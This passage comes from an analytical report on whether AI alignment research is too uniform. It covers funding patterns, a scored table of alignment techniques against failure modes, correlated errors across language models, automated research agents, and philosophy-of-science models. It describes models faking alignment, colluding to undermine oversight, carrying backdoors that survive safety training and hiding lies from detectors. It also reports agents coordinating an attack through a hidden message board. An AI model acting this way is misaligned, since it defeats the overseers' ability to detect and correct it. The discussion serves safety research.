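A 2026 essay makes the other claim, that funders systematically underfund unfamiliar approaches. Because funders have to justify a grant when they make it, they tend to favor projects with clear goals and predictable outputs over projects whose value emerges only along the way. Each rejection may be reasonable, but together they could exclude whole kinds of research. The essay calls for more work that starts from different assumptions, such as research on whether AI could come to care about people rather than merely obey constraints.

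The mechanism is plausible, but the essay doesn't count any rejected proposals, and one of its main examples suggests the opposite. About 1,000 Americans helped write principles for a model, which was as capable as one trained on principles written by company staff, and less biased. The essay presents this as a neglected way of knowing, but Anthropic, one of the leading companies, took part in the project.

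Funders could test the claim by giving two sets of reviewers the same proposal, with one version in the field's usual vocabulary and the other in the applicant's own. If the familiar wording consistently scored higher, a difference in quality could not explain the result, because the underlying project would be identical.

### Two cases from the life sciences

Other sciences offer better data on how established researchers affect the range of ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. This comparison is useful because an early death removes a dominant scientist at a time unrelated to the evidence for their ideas.

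After a star died, former collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 8 percent on average, relative to the comparison subfields. These extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and they drew on different earlier research. Many of the new authors came from outside the subfield. Few of the stars had been in a position to block rivals directly, for instance by editing journals or reviewing grants, so outsiders seem to have stayed away for subtler reasons. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's collaborators held such positions.

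This is good causal evidence that social structure affects who works on what. But the study concerns prominent people in established fields, where plenty of trained outsiders were available, and it doesn't test whether similar organizations produce similar research. The 8 percent increase is also modest. And if the comment about MIRI is right, its retreat led people to leave the area instead of moving in.

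Critics of concentrated research often cite Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of the protein fragment amyloid-beta in the brain triggers the disease. For decades, much of the field's money went to research based on this hypothesis, while one amyloid drug after another failed in trials. Some scientists said that the hypothesis's supporters had made it hard to publish or get funding for research on other explanations.

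Later trials complicate this story. A trial published online in 2022 tested lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid, in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, patients who received it declined 27 percent less than those given a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. A second antibody, donanemab, also slowed decline in a trial published the following year. Both antibodies can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice the benefit.

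The dominant approach has therefore produced results, although they are small so far. That doesn't prove the concentration was wise, because nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have produced with the same money. Researchers also had a strong scientific reason to study amyloid, apart from any social pressure, because rare inherited mutations that increase or alter its production cause Alzheimer's at an early age. The field probably had both good evidence and powerful insiders, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the convergence. Alignment researchers who point to amyloid as a warning face the same difficulty in their own field.

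### How strong the causal evidence is

The evidence that similar organizations cause similar alignment research is weak. It consists mostly of plausible mechanisms, descriptions of a close-knit community, and complaints from people who think the field or its funders have neglected their kind of work. None of it measures what a group would have studied with a different funder, staff or structure. The star-scientist study has a much stronger design, but it is about individuals in another science.

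The rival explanations aren't well tested either. The LessWrong data give some support to the idea that capable models redirected attention, but they only measure what people discussed, and the period they cover overlaps with the FTX collapse. Wentworth's argument about tractability relies on invented examples.

Shared training and networks seem a more likely cause of similar research than legal form or governance, because people can carry ideas between very different employers. This is a judgment about plausibility, and comparing groups that lost Future Fund money with groups that didn't could overturn it. Until someone makes that comparison, a funder who wants different research would do better to look at what a group plans to study and where its researchers learned to think about the problem than to assume that an unusual structure will lead to unusual work.

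## Would the main approaches fail together?

Even if shared training and networks make alignment research more alike, the harm depends on whether the approaches would fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) tried to work out which ones would by scoring seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes. They knew of no earlier study devoted to the question. The scores are the same in the version first posted in October 2025 and the one published in July 2026.

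### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

All seven techniques aim to make a model safe through its training or design:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model makes these comparisons, using principles that people wrote.
- In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
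- In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- In representation engineering, researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then alter them.
- Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
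- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

Dung and Mai left out methods that monitor or test a model after training, including AI control, so their scores don't cover the whole field. They also focused on failure modes that could affect many techniques. A problem that affects only debate, such as people being easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths, matters less to whether the approaches would fail together.

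| Failure mode | What it means | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | Developers can't or won't accept the cost of a safer system, such as weaker performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Extreme or sudden progress | AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in unexpected jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Early deception | Models begin early in training to pretend that they are aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
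| Collusion | AI systems work together to undermine oversight | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Emergent misalignment | Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Hard evaluation | Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
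| Dangerous generalization | Good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

### What the scores suggest

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical scores, with both vulnerable to every failure mode except the safety tax. RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because its feedback comes from people. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a shared method. In all three approaches, developers first train a large model on a huge amount of text, then adjust its behavior with further training. All three also depend on judging an answer being easier than producing it.

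These techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already build models. They also make up much of iterative alignment, the area with the most staff in the Arb Research survey.

Debate and representation engineering largely complement each other, since the only failure mode they share in the table is dangerous generalization. Debate depends on a human judge, who may be unable to follow two systems far more capable than people, whereas representation engineering acts on the model's internal states and doesn't need a judge. But researchers apply representation engineering after the model has gained most of its abilities, so a model that was already deceptive might be able to trick it. Dung and Mai think debate could expose such a model, because honest strategies provably win under idealized conditions. They also think that combining the two techniques could prevent almost all of the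 failure modes, if the techniques are compatible. They recommend much more research on how to fit debate into the way companies now train models.

The table lists few failure modes for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, but both are expensive. A company that adopted either would probably end up with a less capable system than its competitors. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to pursue them.

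The Rao-Stirling index can turn the scores into a rough measure of variety if we define the distance between two techniques as the proportion of their combined failure modes that only one of them has. If a field divides its effort equally among the seven techniques, and we ignore the unclear scores, the effective number of approaches is about 2.2. A different definition of distance would give a different number, but the three techniques in the RLHF group would still count for little more than one approach.

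### How far to trust the scores

The 49 scores are Dung and Mai's judgements, based on argument and earlier research. They ran no experiments, and they call their analysis exploratory and uncertain.

The table also differs from their written explanations in places, and the published version didn't fix this. They write that the AIs handling subtasks in iterated amplification may deceive people or collude, but they mark the technique as safe from both in the table. They describe extreme or sudden progress as a failure mode for Scientist AI, but mark it as unclear in the table. They also say at one point in their discussion that representation engineering escapes dangerous generalization, which contradicts both the table and their explanation of the score.

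The first of these errors affects Dung and Mai's conclusion that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification has four according to the text, twice as many as representation engineering. Using the text's scores throughout also lowers the effective number from 2.2 to 2.0.

The scores also don't distinguish small risks from large ones, which is a more basic problem. A technique counts as vulnerable if a condition gives it a "non-negligible" chance of failing. RLHF and debate are both vulnerable to extreme capability, but debate is meant to work up to a higher level. People might be unable to judge an advanced system's answers directly but still able to follow a debate about them. RLHF would then fail and debate would not, even though the table gives them the same score.

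The table can also make techniques look more independent than they are, because different failure modes may occur together. A model that had learned to deceive its developers might also be more willing to collude with other models. Debate would then fail because of the collusion, and representation engineering would fail because of the deception. The table wouldn't show this connection, because the two techniques don't share either failure mode.

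Researchers also disagree about individual scores. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, expect methods that look inside a model to be especially useful against deception, since it may be hard for a model to deceive without representing the deception internally. Dung and Mai accept that advanced interpretability might catch such a model but don't think anyone can count on it. The disagreement matters to a funder because it is about whether interpretability would back up RLHF or fail alongside it.

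Reis and La Cava divide alignment into "behavioral" and "representational" approaches, much like the Arb Research survey's division into black-box and white-box work. They argue the two research communities have too little contact and most efforts rely on only one approach. They propose "strategic diversity", which means aligning a model with one kind of method and looking for misalignment with a very different kind. If developers train a model to give answers that people like and then test it by asking people whether they like its answers, the model will probably pass whether or not it is safe.

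The paper draws on immunology and cybersecurity, where independent systems check each other's work. The principle is sensible, but the paper argues by analogy and doesn't test whether mixed methods catch more problems. Its main division is also only a rough guide to shared risk. RLHF, debate and iterated amplification are all behavioral by its definition, yet Dung and Mai attribute quite different failure modes to them. The closer integration it proposes between the two communities could itself lead researchers to adopt the same assumptions.

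There is some experimental evidence that alignment techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a "backdoor" in a model so that it misbehaved only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good behavior, and training against adversarial prompts together failed to remove it. The researchers planted the flaw deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such flaws arise naturally. But other teams could test a wider range of techniques the same way, by planting several kinds of flaw and recording which ones each technique misses.

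### A worked example of a common cause

Developers often defend using several imperfect techniques by comparing them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each technique has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. Dung and Mai illustrate the appeal with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together.

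Suppose a field has three approaches, each with a 0.5 chance of failing, and needs only one of them to succeed. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If they always fail together, the chance is 0.5. Most real cases are somewhere in between.

Now suppose all three depend on one assumption, such as the one that Cedar and Dogwood share, that a model's internal states contain concepts people can recognize. There is a 0.3 chance that the assumption is false, in which case all three approaches fail. Each still has a 0.5 chance of failing overall. If r is the chance that an approach fails when the assumption is true, then:

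0.5 = 0.3 + 0.7r

This gives r ≈ 0.286. If the approaches are otherwise independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286³ ≈ 0.32

That is about two and a half times the chance for independent approaches, although each approach is as good as before.

Adding a fourth approach of the same kind lowers the chance that every approach fails only to about 0.305, and adding more of them could never bring it below 0.3. Adding an independent approach that fails 80 percent of the time lowers it to about 0.25. An independent approach could fail 96 percent of the time and still lower that chance as much as the fourth similar one. This is the strongest argument for supporting work that most of the field considers a long shot, such as Birch's theorems.

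But the result depends heavily on how likely the shared assumption is to be false. If that probability were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the chance that the original three approaches all fail would be about 0.15. Adding the fourth similar approach would lower this to 0.10, while adding the independent long shot would lower it only to 0.12. The two additions are about equally good when the assumption has a 0.13 probability of being false.

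Nobody has measured such a probability for a real alignment assumption, and experts disagree widely about many such assumptions. A funder can still calculate the break-even point for a particular choice and judge whether the true probability seems to be above or below it, which is easier than settling on an exact figure.

The example also assumes that a false assumption always makes an approach fail. If each approach had a 10 percent chance of succeeding despite it, the probability that all three fail would be about 0.24, which is lower than 0.32 but still almost twice the figure for independent approaches.

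A hostile AI may know which defenses its developers use, because developers publish many of their methods and later models may learn about them from the papers. This would weaken an argument in *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a post that argues for combining many techniques. After conceding that independence may be its weakest assumption, the post suggests that a hostile AI could not exploit a shared weakness because it wouldn't know which defenses were in use.

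### When every part has to work

Dung and Mai point out that multiplying the failure probabilities of stacked techniques makes sense only if each technique could ensure safety by itself and harm occurs only if they all fail.

Many safety plans fail if any one of their parts fails. Suppose a company wants to use a model that may be trying to sabotage its work. It needs a monitor that notices the sabotage, staff who respond in time, and a reliable way to stop the model.

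Spreading effort across rival plans can do harm when each plan needs all of its parts to work. Suppose a company has enough staff to give each of the three parts of one plan a 90 percent chance of working. If the parts are independent, the plan has about a 73 percent chance of working (0.9³). If the company divides the same staff between two rival three-part plans, each part might have only a 60 percent chance. Each plan would then work about 22 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one works would be about 39 percent.

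When a plan needs every part to work, correlation has the opposite effect and makes success more likely. If three parts each work half the time, the chance that they all work is 0.125 when they are independent and 0.5 when they always succeed or fail together.

Some techniques may be incompatible. Dung and Mai think RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering are fairly easy to combine. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a model becomes capable and aligned in the same process, which is not how developers train today's models. Scientist AI would need a new design. Techniques could also interfere with each other. For example, training a model against a lie detector might teach it to hide its lies from the detector, which would make later checks less reliable.

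An approach can be valuable even if nobody can combine it with the current ones. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. If models trained in the usual way turned out to resist shutdown, developers would benefit from already having another training method.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers increasingly use AI models to search the literature, suggest ideas and check results. Two groups with different funders, staff and methods might share a blind spot because they consult similar models.

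Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly with multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answer choices, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

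Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5 to 6 points more. So a research group that replaces its AI assistant with the best model from another company may gain less independence than it expects.

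Some of the agreement may come from faulty tests. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the correct answer, and the analysis will count this as a shared error. That could also explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy. A question can also have one especially tempting wrong answer, which might fool people too.

Other tests show similar patterns. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

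Taking a vote among several models is therefore less useful than it sounds. In the Colombian study, a vote among 15 models was correct on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was correct on about 90 percent. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it. Shared errors are probably only part of the reason, since weak models can also outvote a strong one.

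The same problem affects research when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating occurs because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer could therefore approve a flawed alignment result and reject a correct one that it can't assess correctly.

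Choosing a research direction is very different from answering a multiple-choice question, so evidence about research ideas is more relevant. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which language models produced 4,000 research ideas and only about 5 percent were not duplicates. That is a good reason to worry about groups that ask a model what to study, though probably less of a concern for groups that use one to fix their code.

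### A simulation of researchers who follow the same advice

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to examine when shared AI advice would narrow a science. Each simulated community had 100 research teams, and each team's strategy was a set of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of one choice could depend on several others, so a change that helped one team might hurt another. Teams could copy a successful neighbor, try a change of their own, or ask an AI tool, which could advise on only 10 of the 20 choices.

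In the first version, the tool's advice to everyone was to copy those 10 choices from whichever team was currently doing best. This reduced the variety of strategies by about 25 percent on average, compared with communities without AI. Light or moderate use of the tool still led to better final strategies when the 10 choices had little connection to the other 10. The tool helped little when the two halves depended more on each other, and heavy reliance on it then made the final strategies worse.

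The tool was most helpful to teams that could explore only 5 of the 20 choices without it. Teams that could explore 15 made quick gains at first, but their communities often ended up with worse strategies than they would have found without AI, because they settled on a good strategy before anyone found a better one.

Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. One tool copied its advice from a randomly chosen team in the top 10 percent, which helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. The other identified the single change that would help each team most, and improved results under a much wider range of conditions. Results improved further when teams spent their own time on the choices the AI couldn't help with.

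The second tool is highly idealized, because it has perfect information about the effect of every change it might suggest. A version that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse. But the teams also know exactly how good their own strategies are. Alignment researchers don't have that information, so an AI assistant might spread a strategy that only looks successful.

The simulation suggests that AI advice is safest on parts of alignment research that researchers can separate from the rest, such as making an experiment run faster. Advice about what to measure or which threat to study would be riskier to follow, because many later choices depend on those decisions.

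### Automated alignment researchers

Some AI agents already do alignment research with little human guidance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods, tested them, and posted the results to a shared leaderboard.

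The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems, including on a test they had never seen. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The best automated method did better than the best human one on all seven problems that these ideas covered. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

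Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The study also measured the variety of the agents' ideas by sorting their methods into families. Variety stayed about the same or fell slightly as the scores rose, and agents that explored more widely didn't get better results. In a separate comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

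This may be evidence that variety doesn't matter much for problems like these. Each one came with several tests, so the agents could tell whether a method was working and improve one idea step by step. Chen and colleagues distinguish such problems from ones that people find hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. Variety is most valuable when nobody can tell which approach is working, and the study wasn't designed to test that case.

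The measure of variety could make the agents look more varied than they are. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent created the list of method families, and another copy of the same model checked the agents' code. If Claude consistently overlooks some kind of method, the agents may never propose it and the list may not include it, so the gap would not show up in the measure.

Automation could also change which research people pay for. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in computing charges, while the human researchers received $150. This gives companies a strong reason to do more of the work that agents can do, which for now is work on problems with clear scores. That shift would strengthen the pull Wentworth describes toward tractable problems, even if no human researcher changed their mind about what matters.

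Much of this work also uses techniques that seem likely to fail together. The agents in the August study adjusted models through further training, as RLHF does. An earlier project listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that agents outperformed human researchers in studying weak-to-strong generalization. If Dung and Mai are right about the shared failure modes, automation has so far mostly added approaches like the fourth one in the worked example. Better versions of these techniques would still be useful, especially if their shared assumptions hold.

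### Can designers keep research agents different?

Several groups have proposed ways to stop research agents from converging. Asaria and colleagues start from the July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They conclude that large populations of agents will organize themselves anyway, so people should design the organization in advance.

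Their design copies the institutions of science. Agents acting as lead researchers compete for computing time by submitting proposals. The agents include "mavericks" who avoid what others have tried, "followers" who extend existing results, and "skeptics" who try to refute them. Three AI judges separately assess each proposal's method, value and boldness. Labs present their results only at occasional conferences, which gives them time to test different ideas before everyone learns which one is ahead. Simulations of how human scientists divide their labor inspired several of these rules.

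Asaria and colleagues have tried this with about ten thousand agents. A human asked them to improve the early training of language models without naming a technique, and the labs converged on building a large model from a smaller trained one. One lab reported reaching the same quality with about 30 percent less computing power, but the labs that tested the claim disagree, and nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers. The labs may have converged because the idea was good, or because the roles didn't create much variety. Asaria and colleagues plan to compare their design with simpler ones given the same computing power.

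In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) tested ASCollab, a system of autonomous agents, on cancer data. The agents have different expertise and attitudes to risk, review each other's work and choose their own collaborators. Experts judged the system's findings to be varied and of good quality, but laboratory experiments have yet to confirm them.

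In both systems, much of the variety comes from instructions that tell an agent what kind of researcher to be. ASCollab uses its underlying language model to write these personalities. These instructions can lead agents to different topics, but they don't change what the model learned in training, so an agent told to be a maverick and one told to be a skeptic might still overlook the same flaw. Liu and colleagues note that designers could also use different models, tools or specialist training. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using different models would help somewhat, though probably less than having agents check their conclusions against experiments or formal proofs.

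A research director who relies on such agents can test them for shared blind spots by hiding known flaws in a set of alignment proposals, asking models from several developers to review the proposals, and comparing which flaws each model misses. If the models mostly miss the same flaws, another AI reviewer would add little protection, and the money would be better spent on a person or an experiment that can catch those flaws.

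## How much variety is worth paying for

A long shot that would fail for different reasons than a popular approach can protect a field better than another version of that approach, but the people who work on it could have worked on something else. Since 1990, philosophers of science have used simple models to study how a research community should divide its effort. These models leave out most of what makes research difficult, so a funder can't use them to determine how many alignment approaches to support. They are more useful for identifying the facts that choice depends on.

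### Dividing researchers between two approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising, so every chemist chooses it, and they still haven't found the structure. Each made a reasonable choice, but the community would have had a better chance if a few had built models.

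How much better depends on what Kitcher calls a return function, which gives an approach's chance of success for each number of people working on it. In his simplest version, the first few people add the most, and the chance levels off at a ceiling no matter how many others join. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches with these chances of success, where n is the number of people on the approach:

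A: 0.8 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.4 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

The first 20 people bring either approach to about 63 percent of its ceiling, and 60 people bring it to 95 percent. Kitcher assumed that at most one method can succeed, which simplifies the algebra. Here the approaches succeed or fail independently, and the field needs only one of them to work.

If all 100 researchers work on A, the chance of success is about 0.795. The best split is 68 on A and 32 on B. A's chance falls only slightly, to 0.773, because the last 32 people were adding very little, while B's chance rises from zero to 0.319. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

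1 − 0.2267 × 0.6808 ≈ 0.846

A divided field needs only 67 people, with 51 on A and 16 on B, to match the undivided one, so variety in this example is worth about a third of the field's staff. Hiring more people for A could not do as well as the best split, because A can never exceed 0.8.

The benefit depends on how correlated the approaches are. Suppose each approach's ceiling is the chance that it is workable at all, and the rest of the formula is the chance that its researchers finish it if it is workable.

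| How A and B are related | Best split (A–B) | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| B is workable only if A is | 100–0 | 0.795 |
| Independent | 68–32 | 0.846 |
| B is workable whenever A isn't | 61–39 | 0.942 |

A funder who knows only that B has half of A's chance therefore doesn't know enough to decide how many people should work on B. It should get nobody in the first case and almost two-fifths of the field in the last.

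### What researchers choose when they want the credit

Kitcher also asked whether a community could reach a good split without anyone planning it. He imagined researchers who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If an approach succeeds, everyone working on it is equally likely to win, so each person's chance of winning is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it. As more people join A, B can become the more attractive choice even though it is less likely to work.

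With the numbers above, these researchers settle at 72 on A and 28 on B, where nobody can gain by switching. The field's chance of success is then 0.845, almost the same as with the best split. The field does much better with selfish researchers than with high-minded ones who all choose the most promising approach.

That result does not account for what happens to the prize when both approaches succeed. If the two groups are then equally likely to finish first, B becomes less attractive, because its researchers will often lose the prize to A's. Researchers settle at a split of about 84 to 16 between A and B, and the field's chance of success falls to 0.835, which is still higher than if everyone worked on A.

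So ambition doesn't necessarily narrow a field. But Kitcher's mechanism works only if crowding makes an approach less rewarding. Someone on a company's post-training team is paid whether or not the team discovers anything, and their salary may not fall when more people join. A researcher who chose B would also need someone to fund it.

### Approaches that need many people

The case for dividing a field is weakest when small groups achieve nothing. Suppose the same formulas apply, except that an approach has no chance with fewer than 80 people. The 68–32 split would then have no chance of success. Even an 80–20 split would be slightly worse than putting everyone on A, because the 20 people on B would be wasted. The field should therefore choose A alone.

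Kitcher considered a less extreme version in which progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and then levels off. For example, suppose an approach reaches its ceiling with 40 people. With fewer than that, it reaches this fraction of the ceiling:

3(n/40)² − 2(n/40)³

A field of 100 people can now bring both approaches to their ceilings, for instance by putting 60 on A and 40 on B. Its chance of success is then 0.88, compared with 0.8 if everyone works on A.

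But researchers who want the prize may never get there. If all 100 work on A, each has a 0.8 percent chance of winning. Anyone who moves to B alone has a chance of about 0.07 percent, so nobody moves. If 20 people move together, each has a 1 percent chance, and others gain by following them until 71 work on A and 29 on B.

Kitcher's solution relies on laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once. He points out that some local autocracy can make a community more flexible. For an unusual alignment approach, one grant to a full team might therefore succeed where the same money spread over isolated researchers in different organizations would not.

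### Can sharing results end a search too early?

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each approach's chance of success. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when they have to find out. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with a group of doctors who can prescribe an old drug or a new one. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse.

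Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandits," or slot machines, because a gambler can learn how well a machine pays only by playing it. Each simulated doctor starts with a random belief about the new drug. In every round, she prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better, usually 1,000 times, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. The new drug is in fact better, with a success rate of 50.1 percent.

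Zollman compared groups of doctors who all see each other's results with groups arranged in a circle, where each doctor sees only two neighbors' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse drug. An unlucky run of results could convince all of them to abandon the new drug at once. Nobody would then prescribe it or collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. In the circle, some doctors wouldn't hear about the bad results and would keep using the new drug.

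Zollman later found that stubborn initial beliefs can have a similar benefit, but that groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree at all. He concluded that a community needs diversity for a while and then has to give it up. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that the mechanisms that create diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

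Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. They found that limiting communication improved accuracy only when learning was hard, meaning that the group was small, each doctor saw few patients per round, and the drugs were almost equally good. With ten doctors and 1,000 prescriptions per round, limiting communication changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points if the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and made no difference at 52.5 percent.

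Limited communication could also be very slow. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 50.1 percent, the fully connected group chose the better drug in 99.12 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent for the circle. But the connected group took 20 rounds on average, and the circle took 1,977.

They also suggest better remedies than hiding data. A field can require more evidence before it gives up on a theory, or it can keep some people investigating whatever looks less promising. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option that seems worse. When they do this often enough, the fully connected group does better than the circle. A research director might therefore publish results widely while paying a few people to continue work that others have abandoned.

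A model with different assumptions gives even less reason to limit communication. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) simulates scientists who explore networks of arguments for rival theories. When they find an objection to their theory, they look for an answer before they consider leaving it. More sharing generally made these communities faster or more successful, and did no harm. But the study's standard of success was lower than Zollman's. It required only that the best theory have at least as many researchers as any rival, while Zollman required everyone to agree on it.

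Parts of alignment research resemble the hard cases, because many approaches have few researchers and it is hard to tell which is best. But Zollman's doctors eventually learn the truth if they keep trying both drugs, because each result is an unbiased sample of how well a drug works. Experiments on today's models might be consistently misleading about much more capable ones. In that case, groups that never shared results could all independently reach the same wrong conclusion, and secrecy would only make it harder for someone else to spot the mistake.

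### The case of peptic ulcers

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers. Doctors once had two main explanations, stomach acid and bacteria. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that cause ulcers. In the usual account, his study led researchers to abandon the bacterial explanation until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease.

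Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether researchers had been taking bacteria seriously before Palmer's study. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers, published between 1943 and 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other factors. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145.

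Most researchers therefore seem to have given up on bacteria before Palmer published anything. Radomski and colleagues describe several likely reasons. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their findings. Surgeons had found that cutting a nerve that controls acid secretion helped patients. Many doctors also thought stress caused ulcers, especially after the disease became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

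The search covers only one decade and one language, so it can't show exactly when or why researchers lost interest. But it removes the main historical example of fast communication leading a whole science astray, and Radomski and colleagues think another would be hard to find. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) still uses the older story to illustrate how a community can settle on an answer too early.

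The case is still a good example of the harm that neglecting an approach can do, since doctors spent decades controlling a disease that antibiotics could cure. It may also be a warning about partial success. Treatments that reduced acid helped patients, which gave researchers a reason to keep improving them. Alignment techniques that make current models behave better without removing the cause of the bad behavior could have the same effect.

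### Mavericks, followers and diverse teams

Other models represent research as exploration. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists moving around a grid. Each square is a way of studying a topic, and its height is the importance of what they would learn there. The landscape is mostly flat, with two hills. "Followers" prefer squares that others have visited, "mavericks" avoid those squares, and a control group ignores what others have done.

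Weisberg and Muldoon reported that followers did worse than the control group and that mavericks vastly outperformed both. They also found that mavericks made followers more productive when the two worked together, so a mixed community could be ideal in many fields.

Much of this depended on programming errors. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found mistakes in the code for two of the three strategies. On flat ground, for instance, scientists in the control group stood still 98 percent of the time. In the original results, groups of ten control scientists that found both peaks took 6,075 steps on average. Alexander and colleagues replaced the control scientists with ones who wandered at random until they reached a hill and then climbed it, and the new scientists took 249 steps. The comparison is somewhat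 unfair because the new scientists could see which way was up, but Alexander and colleagues argue that this can't explain the whole difference.

They also tried more rugged landscapes, where a small change in method can make a large difference. On these landscapes, learning from others and dividing the work helped only in particular circumstances, and scientists may be unable to tell whether those circumstances hold.

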